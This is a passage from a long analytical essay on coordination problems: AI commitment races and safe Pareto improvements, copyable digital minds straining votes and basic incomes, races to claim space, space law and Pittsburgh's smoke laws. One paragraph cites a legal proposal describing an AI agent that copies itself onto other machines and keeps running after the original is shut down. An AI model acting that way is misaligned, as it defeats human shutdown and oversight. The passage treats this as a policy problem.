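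The scheme works only if the representatives bargain in the new game exactly as they would have in the old one. Each country must also be able to see the other's instructions and trust that they are binding. Its own instructions must apply only if the other's match, because a country that left its army at home while its rival did not would get −5. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies a less demanding version based on promises that others can later tell were broken, such as a promise to disarm.

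Two countries could apply the same idea to a territorial dispute by using a simulator they both trust instead of fighting a war. If it gave one side a 70 per cent chance of victory, they could award the territory by a lottery with those odds. An AI system could also have a "surrogate goal", an added aversion to some harmless event. A blackmailer could then threaten to cause that event instead of real damage, and nobody would suffer if he carried out the threat.

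Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the method by letting players pay one another. In one of their examples, a player can concede outright, which gives the winner 8 and the loser nothing. No player would concede outright without compensation. If the winner commits in advance to pay back 3, the winner keeps 5 and the loser gets 3, whereas the ordinary result of one player yielding is 5 and 1. In tests on randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements considerably more common and larger. The tests measured how often a suitable deal exists and did not examine how often real rivals would accept one.

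Rivals might refuse a safe improvement because making conflict less harmful can encourage bolder demands, much as insurance can make people less careful. They might also disagree about which one to adopt, which would restart the quarrel. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines when each agent would choose such a scheme for itself. Under certain assumptions about their beliefs, the agents would adopt one that leaves each at least as well off as if it had given in completely. In the drivers' game, this would replace a payoff of −10 with at least 1. But the agents must verify what the others would have done in different circumstances, which is much harder than reading a signed promise.

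### Would capable agents avoid the trap?

In the drivers' game, racing to commit is the better choice for each driver, even if both understand the whole payoff table. An agent clever enough to be dangerous might also be clever enough to foresee where a commitment race leads, but in a game with these payoffs, foresight alone would not give it a reason to stop racing.

The size of the possible disaster is a better reason for hope. If a crash is worth −10, racing against a rival who also races is better than waiting only if the chance that both commit at the same moment is below 12 per cent. If a crash is worth −1,000, that chance must be below about 1 in 670. Agents that feared a catastrophic war would therefore race only if they were almost sure of avoiding a crash. But an agent that believes it is well ahead may be that confident and still be wrong.

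Agents could also refuse unfair demands only some of the time, which is less destructive than always refusing. Suppose A demands 67 of 100 units from B, which thinks an even split is fair. If B accepts slightly less than three quarters of the time, A averages a little under 50 units and gains nothing by demanding more than half. If A makes the demand anyway because it sincerely thinks 67 is fair, they still reach a deal nearly three times in four, whereas they would never reach one if B always refused. This works well in a simple division, but nobody has yet turned it into a general rule for many agents that learn about one another over time.

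*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that a superintelligent system could escape a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. In April 2025 its author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument, but he still thought his solution might keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, and developers could accidentally rule them out. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The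 center's researchers also have the impression, not based on a systematic test, that current models reason poorly about these schemes.

Torges thinks today's developers are better placed to solve the problem than the systems they will build. The developers don't yet know which bargaining rule would favour them, so they have less reason to fight over it. They could agree to train their systems in compatible ways or build a single system together. He prefers a joint system because it would have no counterpart to bargain with, but expects it would be harder for separate companies to organise. Developers could also run test negotiations between their systems before release, to find incompatible demands while they can still change them.

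## Population, votes and income when minds can be copied

Bostrom's line about the knots follows his passage on limiting population. The Bayesian Investor blog's review of *Deep Utopia* criticizes him for raising the danger that population growth could use up the world's wealth without making clear whether the problem has a good answer. Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, have discussed the problem in more detail elsewhere, as it applies to digital minds.

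### Malthus's problem and why it eased

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that when population can grow faster than output, wages fall to near subsistence, the least that people can live on. A new crop makes families better off for a while, so more of their children survive, and the larger population uses up the gain. Having another child may make sense for each couple even if the resulting population growth leaves everyone poorer.

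The Malthusian model was a fair description of most of history. But since Malthus wrote, world population has grown about eightfold and average income more than tenfold. Output grew faster than population, and as families became richer, most chose to have fewer children. In a post on the economics website Econlib, Bryan Caplan calls the model a colossal failure for biological humans, though he thinks it would finally apply to minds that people could copy like software.

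In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suspects that low birth rates may be temporary. A group that has more children, and passes on the tendency to do so, will make up a growing share of the population. But a human group that grows by 1 per cent a year takes 70 years to double, which leaves everyone else plenty of time to respond.

### What fast copying changes

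Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that software can be copied quickly, easily and exactly, given the hardware to run it. If a digital mind earns more than its hardware costs, its owner can buy hardware for another copy. The copy needs no childhood and can start work at once. Population changes that would take humans centuries could therefore happen within a fraction of a human lifetime.

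Copying could continue until wages fell to the cost of running one more copy, which might be too little for a human to live on. Owners would also have a reason to delete older minds and run better ones on the same machines, so many minds might live only briefly, although they could have lived for a very long time.

Settling space would not remove the limit. Suppose a population doubles every year while its settlers spread in all directions at the speed of light. The volume they can reach grows with the cube of the time since they left. Between years 100 and 101, the population doubles, while the volume grows by about 3 per cent. The volume grows faster than the population only for the first four years. Slower copying postpones the problem, but a population growing by 1 per cent a year would still start growing faster than the volume after about 300 years.

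Elections and public payments would come under pressure much sooner. Suppose a country divides a fixed $2 trillion a year equally among 100 million citizens, or $20,000 each. One million new citizens who can copy themselves then join, and this group doubles every year.

| Year | Copyable citizens | Their share of the vote | Payment to each citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1% | $19,800 |
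| 5 | 32 million | 24% | $15,150 |
| 6 | 64 million | 39% | $12,200 |
| 7 | 128 million | 56% | $8,770 |
| 10 | 1,024 million | 91% | $1,780 |

The copyable citizens outnumber the rest in year seven, and from then on the payment is too small for a human who needs $10,000 a year. After ten doublings, everyone's payment is about $1,780. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because the first extra copy brings its maker's household nearly $20,000 a year and costs every other citizen about a fiftieth of a cent. If a copy costs $1,000 a year to run, making another is profitable until the payment falls to $1,000, when there are 2 billion citizens.

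The fund might grow, because copies could work and pay taxes. Nobody would lose if each copy paid in as much as it drew out. But once copying had pushed wages down to the cost of running a mind, workers would have nothing to spare for taxes. The government would have to tax the owners of land, energy and hardware instead, and by year ten it would need about $22.5 trillion to pay everyone $20,000.

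### What Shulman and Bostrom propose

Most democracies accept, at least roughly, that citizens should have equal votes, equal access to welfare payments and the freedom to reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom argue that fast copying would force a society to compromise on some of these. In an article quoted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015), the law professor Ryan Calo similarly wondered which right people would take away from a sentient machine that asked both to copy itself and to vote.

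Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules people would accept for themselves if they had the same abilities as digital minds. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would probably limit births, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to post a bond covering the child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that nobody could win an election by paying for the most duplicates. One possible rule would make people share their own vote with their copies. If such rules would be acceptable for humans, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds. The test reflects their view that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.

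In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They add that a universal basic income would need limits on reproduction even in the short run. They also want rules to protect the new minds, because a firm that makes workers for profit may not care about them as parents usually care about their children. They offer these propositions tentatively and do not fully endorse them.

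The earlier paper also considers how to divide the world's resources if some digital minds are "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being from the same resources than a human can. The energy that keeps one person alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. A simple utilitarian would give everything to the digital minds, even if humanity died out. Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which the super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent. Utilitarians would lose almost nothing, and Shulman and Bostrom think humans might find this at least 90 per cent as good as having everything, because the economy would be much richer. If output grew 10,000-fold, 0.01 per cent of it would equal everything the world produces now.

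*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper never explains its figure of 90 per cent. The figure presumably rests on the assumption that extra wealth matters little to people who are already rich. The essay also finds little evidence in the paper that digital minds would be cheap to run. The *Propositions*, by the same authors as the paper, suggest a more generous share for existing humans, such as 10 per cent.

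Shulman and Bostrom think any such division would be harder to maintain than to describe. Humans would have to rely on a promise from minds that outnumbered and outpaced them, which is another commitment problem.

### Why a limit is easier to adopt early

Suppose the country in the table can limit copying only by a two-thirds vote. The original citizens can pass the limit by themselves in year five, when they have 76 per cent of the votes, but not in year six, when their majority falls to 61 per cent. Some copies might also support a limit, since further copying would reduce their payments. But copies made to support a cause would presumably vote for it.

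An early limit on copying would also be harder to repeal, because the citizens with the most to gain from repeal would remain a small minority while it held. A law that only reduced payments to copies would lack this protection, since the copies could grow into a majority and repeal it.

Before copies exist, a limit takes nothing away from anyone. Later, it might hurt millions of minds that need next month's payment to keep running, and companies that make their money by copying them. As with the choice of a bargaining rule for AI systems, agreement is also easier while nobody knows which minds would multiply or which party they would vote for.

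A national limit on copying minds would protect elections at home, but copies abroad could still compete with the country's workers or strengthen a rival state. Bostrom and Shulman warn the most ethically concerned countries and companies not to burden themselves so heavily that they fall behind, and would prefer that several parties act together.

They also wrote in 2023 that it was premature to call for government regulation when people knew so little, and warned against making too many specific permanent choices early. That advice is hard to reconcile with acting before copies have votes. A temporary limit on copying that voters had to renew every few years might be a reasonable compromise. If the limit kept the number of copies small, the original citizens could still renew it, and the few digital minds that existed could take part in the decision.

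### Sharing one vote or one income

If copies had to share the original's vote, the million copyable citizens would keep about 1 per cent of the vote however often they copied themselves. After ten doublings, each copy would have 1/1,024 of a vote. This might seem fair while the copies were nearly identical, but after twenty years of separate lives they might disagree about everything and still have to share one vote. Human parents, by contrast, keep their full vote when their children grow up and get their own.

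Officials would also have to decide which minds count as copies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen instances of the AI model Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting agents by looking for coherent sets of beliefs and desires. But by this standard, copies that began as one agent might become several as their views diverged. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) add in *Artificial Persons* that some minds might merge again after splitting, and they see no clear answer to how many votes such an entity should have. A company could avoid the rule that copies share a vote by training new minds from scratch, since these would not be copies of any existing voter.

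Copies could share a basic income in the same way. If each needs $1,000 a year, one payment of $20,000 would support twenty of them. The Effective Altruism Forum essay suggests paying according to need instead, noting that many countries pay disabled people extra benefits and few people consider this unfair to everyone else. Suppose the government in the table pays each human $15,000 and each digital mind $1,000. Equal payments would fall below $15,000 in year six. If payments were based on need, the fund would run short only three years later, in year nine.

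Shared votes and incomes would not stop copies from competing for work and driving down wages. If a billion copies then could not pay for their own hardware, the government would struggle to keep a promise not to rescue them. Having the creator pay a bond in advance would be safer. At a 4 per cent return, $25,000 would cover a copy's running costs of $1,000 a year indefinitely. But rich people could still afford to make a great many copies.

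### Control of hardware

The state can limit votes and payments through its registers, because citizens have to ask it for both. To limit copying, it would have to enforce the limit wherever a mind could run. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would need to be able to monitor even privately owned computers, partly to protect minds that someone might imprison or abuse there. A digital inspector, whose code anyone could check, could search a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and discard its other memories of the search. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

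Such inspectors are hypothetical, but software that copied itself would cause problems even if it had no moral status. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, describes an AI agent that copies itself to other machines, including household devices. The copies keep working after someone shuts down the original. Unregistered copies could claim public money in a government department's name, and nobody could shut them all down from one place.

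Like a treaty based on counting chips, a limit on copying minds would be easiest to enforce while only large data centres could run many of them. If small, cheap devices could later run many minds, inspectors might have to search homes.

### Would early limits be unjust?

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. She cannot vote, own property or sign a contract of her own accord, and the company that made her does not let her develop political views. If people set these rules before creating her, she would be bound by decisions she had no say in. Shulman and Bostrom take this worry seriously. They ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be akin to racial supremacy, and note that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans.

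Everyone is born under laws that other people made, but citizens of a democracy can vote to change them. A rule that denies votes to existing minds is therefore more open to the charge of injustice than a limit on how many minds people create. A limit restricts minds that want to copy themselves, but it does not take away their votes. A society could admit a small number of digital minds and give each one a full vote.

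Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system without feelings could be a person if it had a sense of justice and its own idea of a good life. They do not think today's systems qualify. They want societies to consider beforehand whether to create systems that would, because people would owe those systems respect. They report that since 2022 a dozen American states have considered bills that would deny AI systems legal personhood in advance. Such a law would prevent copies from outvoting humans, but someone like Emma could not vote to change it.

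*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans, but warns that some rights could help digital people take power.

Developers might instead design digital minds to support limits on copying. Shulman and Bostrom think this could be defensible, because programmers have to give a mind some preferences and there may be no natural default. They acknowledge that many people would object if parents engineered a child's wishes in this way. The *Propositions* warn that consent is not always enough to protect a digital mind. If employers wanted compliant workers, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

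### What the case depends on

Nobody knows whether a computer can be conscious, but AI could lower wages either way if it can do people's work and is cheap to copy. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, notes that average wages have risen through two centuries of automation but argues that AGI could reverse this trend.

Whether copies get votes and payments depends on what people believe about digital minds. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts what the public would think ten years after the first digital mind is created, and about 50 answered each question. Their median forecasts were that 60 per cent of citizens would believe digital minds existed, 50 per cent would want to give them basic protection from harm, and 30 per cent would support further civil rights. If these forecasts are right, copies would probably not get the vote quickly, and the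 first year in the table could be decades away.

The argument also depends on someone wanting to keep making copies and being able to pay for them. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects demand to limit the number of digital minds more than computing power does. He counts AI systems that have traits such as stable goals, personality and intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. His median forecast, based on how people might use these systems, is about 5 million in 2030, 250 million in 2035, 560 million in 2040 and 870 million in 2045. The number doubles about every eleven months between 2030 and 2035, but only about every eight years between 2040 and 2045. The forecast is very uncertain, and the top of his 95 per cent range for 2035 is about 20 billion.

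The digital minds Shiller discusses are mainly companions, workers and characters in simulations. If each one also received a vote and $20,000 a year, people would have new reasons to make them. Schwitzgebel argues that a single lineage that keeps multiplying is enough to cause a problem, even if everyone else shows restraint. If one mind and its copies doubled in number every year, there would be over a billion of them after thirty years. But each copy would need hardware, so a government could slow the growth by refusing to pay for that hardware.

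### Hanson's crowded world

The economist Robin Hanson takes a more favourable view of a world full of copies. His book *The Age of Em* is about "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Employers copy them, often in whole teams, and delete most copies after a short task. Ems spend most of their time working for near-subsistence wages and live mainly in virtual reality, on computers crowded into a few hot cities, while humans live comfortably on the margins of this society.

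In a passage that Caplan quotes in a 2016 Econlib post, Hanson points out that such wages were normal for almost all animals and, until a few hundred years ago, for almost all humans. Poverty might also be less painful for an em. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind need not suffer from disease, ageing or bad weather, and virtual goods would be cheap. Caplan doubts that ems would have the rich lives Hanson describes, because he expects employers to copy the humblest workaholics they could find. Hanson tells readers who would still disown such descendants, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong," in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's earlier book.

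In another Econlib post from 2016, Caplan argues that Hanson's scenario is very bright for biological humans, who would earn no wages but enjoy immense prosperity. That prosperity would have to come from what they owned, so it would depend on property rights that the ems, if they could vote, would have the numbers to abolish.

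## The race to claim resources in space

Nearly everything in the universe is unowned, and strong defences would not determine who gets it. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that probes from Earth could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. States, companies or digital minds that wanted the same stars could divide them by agreement or race for them. Nobody has settled even the Moon, so the evidence about such a race comes from physics and economic models.

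### Hanson's wildfire

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked whether a wave of alien colonists could have passed through our part of the universe and left it looking as empty as it does. In his model, colonists travel in "seeds", which might be small machines that can copy themselves. A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows into a colony that launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each one goes to whoever arrives first.

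Suppose each jump covers 10 light-years at half the speed of light, and a colony grows for 30 years before it launches the next one. A generation then takes 50 years, and the frontier advances at a fifth of the speed of light. A lineage that spends ten more years at each stop, perhaps building cities, takes 60 years per generation. After 1,000 light-years it is a thousand years behind, and others have taken the best oases. Lineages that travel at the highest average speed they can sustain eventually control the frontier, whatever the first colonists valued.

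Expanding faster does not make life more comfortable for the colonists. If each colony left two surviving colonies on average, some could pull ahead by launching a little sooner or aiming a little further and accepting fewer survivors. This competition continues until only one seed per colony survives on average, even if each colony launches a trillion. Sturdier seeds therefore become extremely valuable. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the rate of loss along the way lets one in a million survive.

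Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists would use whatever supported rapid growth and move on, and those who fell behind would try to catch up instead of building a lasting civilization. No colony could improve matters alone, because one that slowed down would only fall behind. He acknowledges that he did not model coordination among colonies, or slower waves of colonists with other preferences. In a later chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, he estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that similar assumptions describe at least 5 per cent of our descendants well.

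### What the last bit of speed costs

The kinetic energy of a mass m at speed v is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). This energy rises without limit as v approaches c, while further increases in speed save less and less time. The table shows both for a journey of a million light-years.

| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Energy of motion, in multiples of mc² | Arrival after a light signal | Mass used to deliver 1 kg and stop |
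|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 10,101 years | 100 kg |
| 0.999 | 21.4 | 1,001 years | 1,000 kg |
| 0.9999 | 69.7 | 100 years | 10,000 kg |
| 0.99999 | 222.6 | 10 years | 100,000 kg |

Going from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram and saves about 9,100 years. Going on to 0.9999 takes another 3.3 times as much and saves only about 900. The last column is for a probe that carries fuel to stop itself, with a launcher and an engine that both turn mass into energy perfectly. In that case, each extra nine in the speed takes ten times as much energy and removes nine tenths of the remaining delay.

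A difference of 9,100 years could decide which racer gets a galaxy, and 900 extra kilograms per probe is tiny compared with a galaxy. A rival can reason the same way and add another nine to its probes' speed. Even the fastest speed in the table would take few resources compared with those at stake. Sending a one-kilogram payload to each of 10 billion galaxies at that speed, with fuel to stop, would use up about as much mass as an asteroid 9 kilometres across.

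Dust may end the competition for speed earlier. At 0.99 of light speed, a grain weighing one milligram hits with the energy of about 130 tonnes of TNT. A heavier probe can survive larger grains, but the thin gas between the stars also acts on it like a beam of radiation and heats it. Because of these hazards, using more fuel to go faster gives no advantage beyond some speed.

### Long jumps and short ones

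Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reaches a less wasteful result by assuming that probes can cross enormous distances in one jump. A civilization then needs only a few generations to reach most of what it will ever reach, so the launchers' choices matter much more than any later selection. In his later chapter, Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly travel a million light-years in a single voyage. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in 10-light-year jumps takes 10,000 generations, and over that distance a lineage that is 1 per cent faster gains a lead of about 1,000 light-years.

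Sandberg also considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time. A group that builds a fraction f of its mass into probes and turns the rest into energy can launch them at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Suppose one group has 100 units of mass, its rival has 60, and each builds 30 units of probes. The richer group's probes travel at 95% of light speed and the rival's at 87%, so the richer group reaches every destination first, with a lead of about 106 years at a distance of 1,000 light-years.

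The poorer group could try to win some of the targets by sending only 10 units of probes, with all its energy behind them, to a third of the targets. But if the richer group sees this, it can put slightly more than 60 units of energy behind its own probes to those targets and still have almost 40 for the rest, where it no longer has a competitor. When each side can see what the other is doing, the richer group takes everything. The poorer group's main hope is secrecy, which gives it a reason to launch early and without warning.

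The richer group can still lose by being careless. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources sends a probe straight to a destination 200 light-years away, and it arrives after 240 years. Its rival would take 361 years to get there directly, but can arrive in 214 years if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources to launch a faster probe.

Critics of Hanson's model also doubt that colonists who care only about expansion would have much of an advantage. Suppose one civilization wants only to spread, and another wants to fill its stars with happy people. The second can race just as hard and turn to its own aims once no empty stars remain within reach. Its probes would need instructions for that later stage, but these would add little to the factories and navigation data that any probe has to carry. If the extra weight slowed them by one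 part in a trillion, they would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years. Even that gap would eventually be decisive if the race went on forever, but it has to end because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

This strategy requires probes that keep their makers' aims for billions of years, which might be possible with the error-checking methods for preserving a regime's values. The strategy would stop the pure expanders from taking everything, but both civilizations would still waste whatever resources the race required.

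People disagree about how many resources such a race would use up. Some think a civilization could reach nearly the highest useful speed with a tiny share of its resources, so using more would be pointless. Others reply that a racer at the speed limit could still send more probes or armed escorts, an exception Sandberg allows for. Once neither side can go faster, each extra probe adds another chance of winning, so the race can use up any amount of resources.

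A simple example shows how much the race could waste. Suppose two rivals each own half of a galaxy worth 100, and a second galaxy, also worth 100, is unclaimed. Each rival wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to the resources it spends. Each then does best by spending 25, so together they use up half of the first galaxy, split the second equally, and end up with 75 each. If they had agreed to split it equally without a race, they would have had 100 each. With four equal rivals, the race uses up three quarters of the first galaxy.

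The example assumes that spending more resources always wins more territory. If the first few probes to arrive can secure a galaxy and nobody can overtake them, extra spending achieves nothing, and Sandberg's account of a race that uses few resources fits better. If probes often fail, or colonists have to stop every few light-years, the result is closer to Hanson's.

Hanson and Sandberg assume that occupied stars are hard to capture. Sandberg reasons that defenders could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would spend resources on the journey and gain nothing. Assadi considers such a defensive advantage a way to escape competition. But it intensifies competition for empty stars, because arriving first is worth much more if the first arrival can keep what it takes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that defenders would probably have the advantage,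 partly because they could surround a star system with dust that would destroy fast-moving attackers. It warns that the first division of the stars might then last indefinitely.

### After the probes have left

A probe travelling near light speed is hard to recall, because even a signal moving at light speed gains on it slowly. If a government launches a probe at 0.99 of light speed and sends a recall signal a year later, the signal takes 99 years to reach it, by which time the probe is 99 light-years away. At 0.999 of light speed, the signal takes 999 years. The recall also works only if the probe obeys it. Its makers would therefore have to build in any restraints before launch.

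Distance weakens agreements between settlements as slow detection weakened the contractors' agreement, by delaying the response to a violation. With a discount factor of 0.97 a year, that agreement survives a lag of 22 years but not 23. Two settlements 11 light-years apart could just sustain it, because one would see a violation after 11 years and its response would take at least another 11 to arrive. At 12 light-years, the lag would be at least 24 years, which is too long. For settlements at opposite ends of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, the lag would be at least 200,000 years, and each would need a yearly discount factor of about 0.9999965.

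In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson argues that coordination can last for a while after the first colonists leave. As long as the home system is growing or innovating rapidly, it can send richer and better-equipped missions after anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows and everyone has the same mature technology, pursuers can no longer catch up, and threats and rewards from home have little effect on the frontier. It becomes too late to reach an agreement once enough colonists with different aims are moving away fast enough.

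The difficulty of reaching higher speeds suggests that the time available to overtake a rule-breaker depends on how far away the target is. If a rule-breaker leaves at 0.99 of light speed, a pursuer at 0.999 can start up to 9,100 years later and still be first to a galaxy a million light-years away. For a star 100 light-years away, the pursuer has to leave within 11 months. The chance to overtake would disappear almost at once for the nearest stars, but could last thousands of years for distant galaxies. This is true only as long as the pursuer can still build a faster spacecraft.

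Sandberg does not expect the journeys themselves to use up a significant part of the universe, but he wants settlers to agree on ground rules before they lose contact with one another. He cites an argument that resources could be up to 10³⁰ times more valuable in the far future, but rivals who fear losing them may use them early. The 10³⁰ figure depends on very speculative claims about what civilizations could do in a much colder universe, but the need to agree before losing contact follows from the speed of light alone.

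### What space law settles

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, bars states from claiming the Moon, the planets or any other part of outer space as their territory, including by occupying or using it. States must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, and they keep jurisdiction over the objects they launch.

The Outer Space Treaty does not specify whether a company that digs up ice on the Moon owns the ice. It provides no court or police force to deal with a state that breaks it, and any member can leave with a year's notice. It was written with the Moon and nuclear weapons in orbit in mind, not machines that could settle another star. Jurisdiction over such a machine would have little practical effect once orders took centuries to reach it.

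Governments have filled the gap on resources in different ways. The Moon Agreement of 1979 described the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own what they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar ones. More than fifty countries have signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles from 2020, which state that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. The accords are not legally binding, and China and Russia have not signed them. As of 2026, no binding global rule determines who may take how much. A working group of the United Nations committee on outer space is drafting principles and is due to finish in 2027.

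*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes much stricter limits, because one country or company could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent dominance by taking resources first. Russia expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and still benefits from that land. In space, the leader might gain this dominance without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer. If international law clearly banned exclusive claims, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

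The proposals range from a shared norm, to required UN approval, to a complete ban on owning or using resources in space. The limits could be temporary, or start only when the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Missions beyond the Solar System would need broad international consensus. The paper predicts major new space agreements by around 2027, though based mostly on correspondence with senior international officials.

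Banning unauthorised missions to other stars should be easiest while nobody can launch one, because no government would have to give up a project and none knows whether it would win the race. Launches would also be easier to detect. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 0.99 of light speed takes about half a per cent of the electricity the world now generates in a year, even with perfect equipment, so nobody could do it unnoticed. An industry that captured much of the Sun's output could launch 10 billion such probes with 14 seconds of its power. By then, inspectors might have to watch every large power station in the Solar System.

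A temporary ban would sacrifice little if everyone kept to it. Waiting a century adds about 0.01 per cent to the time needed to reach a galaxy a million light-years away. But one party could set out during the wait, so the ban would need inspections as well as a signed agreement.

### Would settlers go to war?

Some critics see a larger danger in expansion itself, which rules for dividing space would not address. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would evolve into many different species with their own cultures, religions and politics. These species would be too far apart for any government to keep the peace, and would live in constant fear of attack. Torres drew on Thomas Hobbes, who thought people without a common power over them live in a state of war even when they are not fighting.

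The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a related case in his book *Dark Skies* (2020), about dangers nearer to Earth. Space already has a military use, since long-range nuclear missiles are designed to fly through it. Technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. A rock 500 metres across that struck at 20 kilometres a second would release about 500 times as much energy as the largest American hydrogen bomb test. The asteroid would take a long time to arrive, and others might see it coming, but they would need their own spacecraft to stop it.

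*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a published reply to Torres, argues that wars between stars would rarely be worth fighting. An attacker would need decades or longer to arrive, and the defenders would have the advantage in supplies and information and could destroy whatever the attacker came for. Billions of undefended stars would be easier to take. A movement that wanted to spread its beliefs could do so more easily by radio. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way with the kind of galaxy-destroying weapon Torres imagines would take tens of millions of years and the energy from converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns.

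These are good reasons not to expect wars of plunder. They apply less to wars that start from fear, because an attacker who only wants to remove a threat doesn't need to capture anything. Hanson thinks that invading a developed oasis would usually take too many resources, but that weapons able to destroy one from a distance might take few enough to be practical. If so, neighbours who could see what the other was building only years later would face the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe, with a longer delay in observing each other than any on Earth.

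The reply also argues that aggression is a product of biological evolution, and that minds that design their own successors could get rid of it. But rational states can fight without an aggressive instinct. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the reply's own prediction that a species devoted to making spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips and fill the universe with its own values. That is natural selection among designed minds, and it is close to what Hanson's model predicts.

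This dispute, like the economics, depends on distance. According to the reply, messages within the Solar System take minutes or hours, and messages between neighbouring stars take years, which is comparable to communication in some ancient empires. A colony on Mars could trade with Earth and share its laws, so Torres's argument applies much better to remote stars. The danger Deudney sees in moving asteroids exists only within the Solar System. Someone could therefore reasonably support a base on Mars, want strict controls on moving asteroids, and oppose sending probes to other stars for now.

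Staying on Earth would not remove the causes of conflict either. If new kinds of minds and cultures are dangerous because they are different, they would be more dangerous sharing one planet, and the reply warns that preventing such diversity would take a repressive government. If other intelligent species exist, they might take the resources that people left alone. And a species confined to one planet will eventually meet a disaster it cannot survive. The reply cites a traditional estimate that the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction is about 1 in 100 million a year. At that rate, waiting another century would add a risk of about one in a million, which leaves plenty of time to agree on rules first.

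## Technologies that make agreement easier

Settlers bound for other stars would have to agree on rules before they lost contact, but by then people could have much better ways of making and keeping agreements than they do today. An optimist would argue that the inventions that threaten old agreements also make new ones possible, and that some inventions remove the need for agreement.

### How Pittsburgh lost its smoke

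People in Pittsburgh complained about coal smoke as early as 1804, according to the journal article *Air pollution in Pittsburgh*. In the 1940s the city still sometimes had to turn on its street lights at midday. Coal was cheap and local, and a household that paid more for a cleaner fuel would breathe almost the same air as before, because nearly all the smoke came from other people.

In 1941 Pittsburgh passed a law that required households to burn a cleaner fuel, such as treated coal, or to install burners that made less smoke. It put off enforcement until 1947 because of the war. Meanwhile, German submarines were sinking oil tankers off the Gulf coast, so the federal government built two pipelines to carry oil from Texas to the East. After the war a private company bought them and converted them to natural gas. Tarr (2003), in *The Changing Face of Pittsburgh*, reports that more than half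 of the city's households switched from coal to gas between 1945 and 1950. Railways were replacing coal with diesel at about the same time.

Tarr thinks the pipelines caused most of the switch away from coal, though the law "helped hasten the changeover". Barreca, Clay and Tarr (2014), in *Coal, Smoke, and Death*, report that across the country the share of households heating with coal fell from 55 to 35 per cent between 1940 and 1950. Gas had become cheaper, miners' strikes had made coal unreliable, and converting a furnace cost about $163, or 4 per cent of an average household's yearly spending. In Chicago the share fell from about 85 to 63 per cent, according to Chicago Public Library's *Coal, Continued*. Pittsburgh switched faster, as one would expect if the law helped, but the city may also have had better access to gas.

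St. Louis is better evidence for the effect of a smoke law, because it passed a strict ordinance in 1940, before pipelines brought cheap gas. According to an account carried by the radio station 860 AM The Answer, the city's skies were never as black again, even during the war. The mayor lost re-election in 1941 and blamed the higher cost of fuel.

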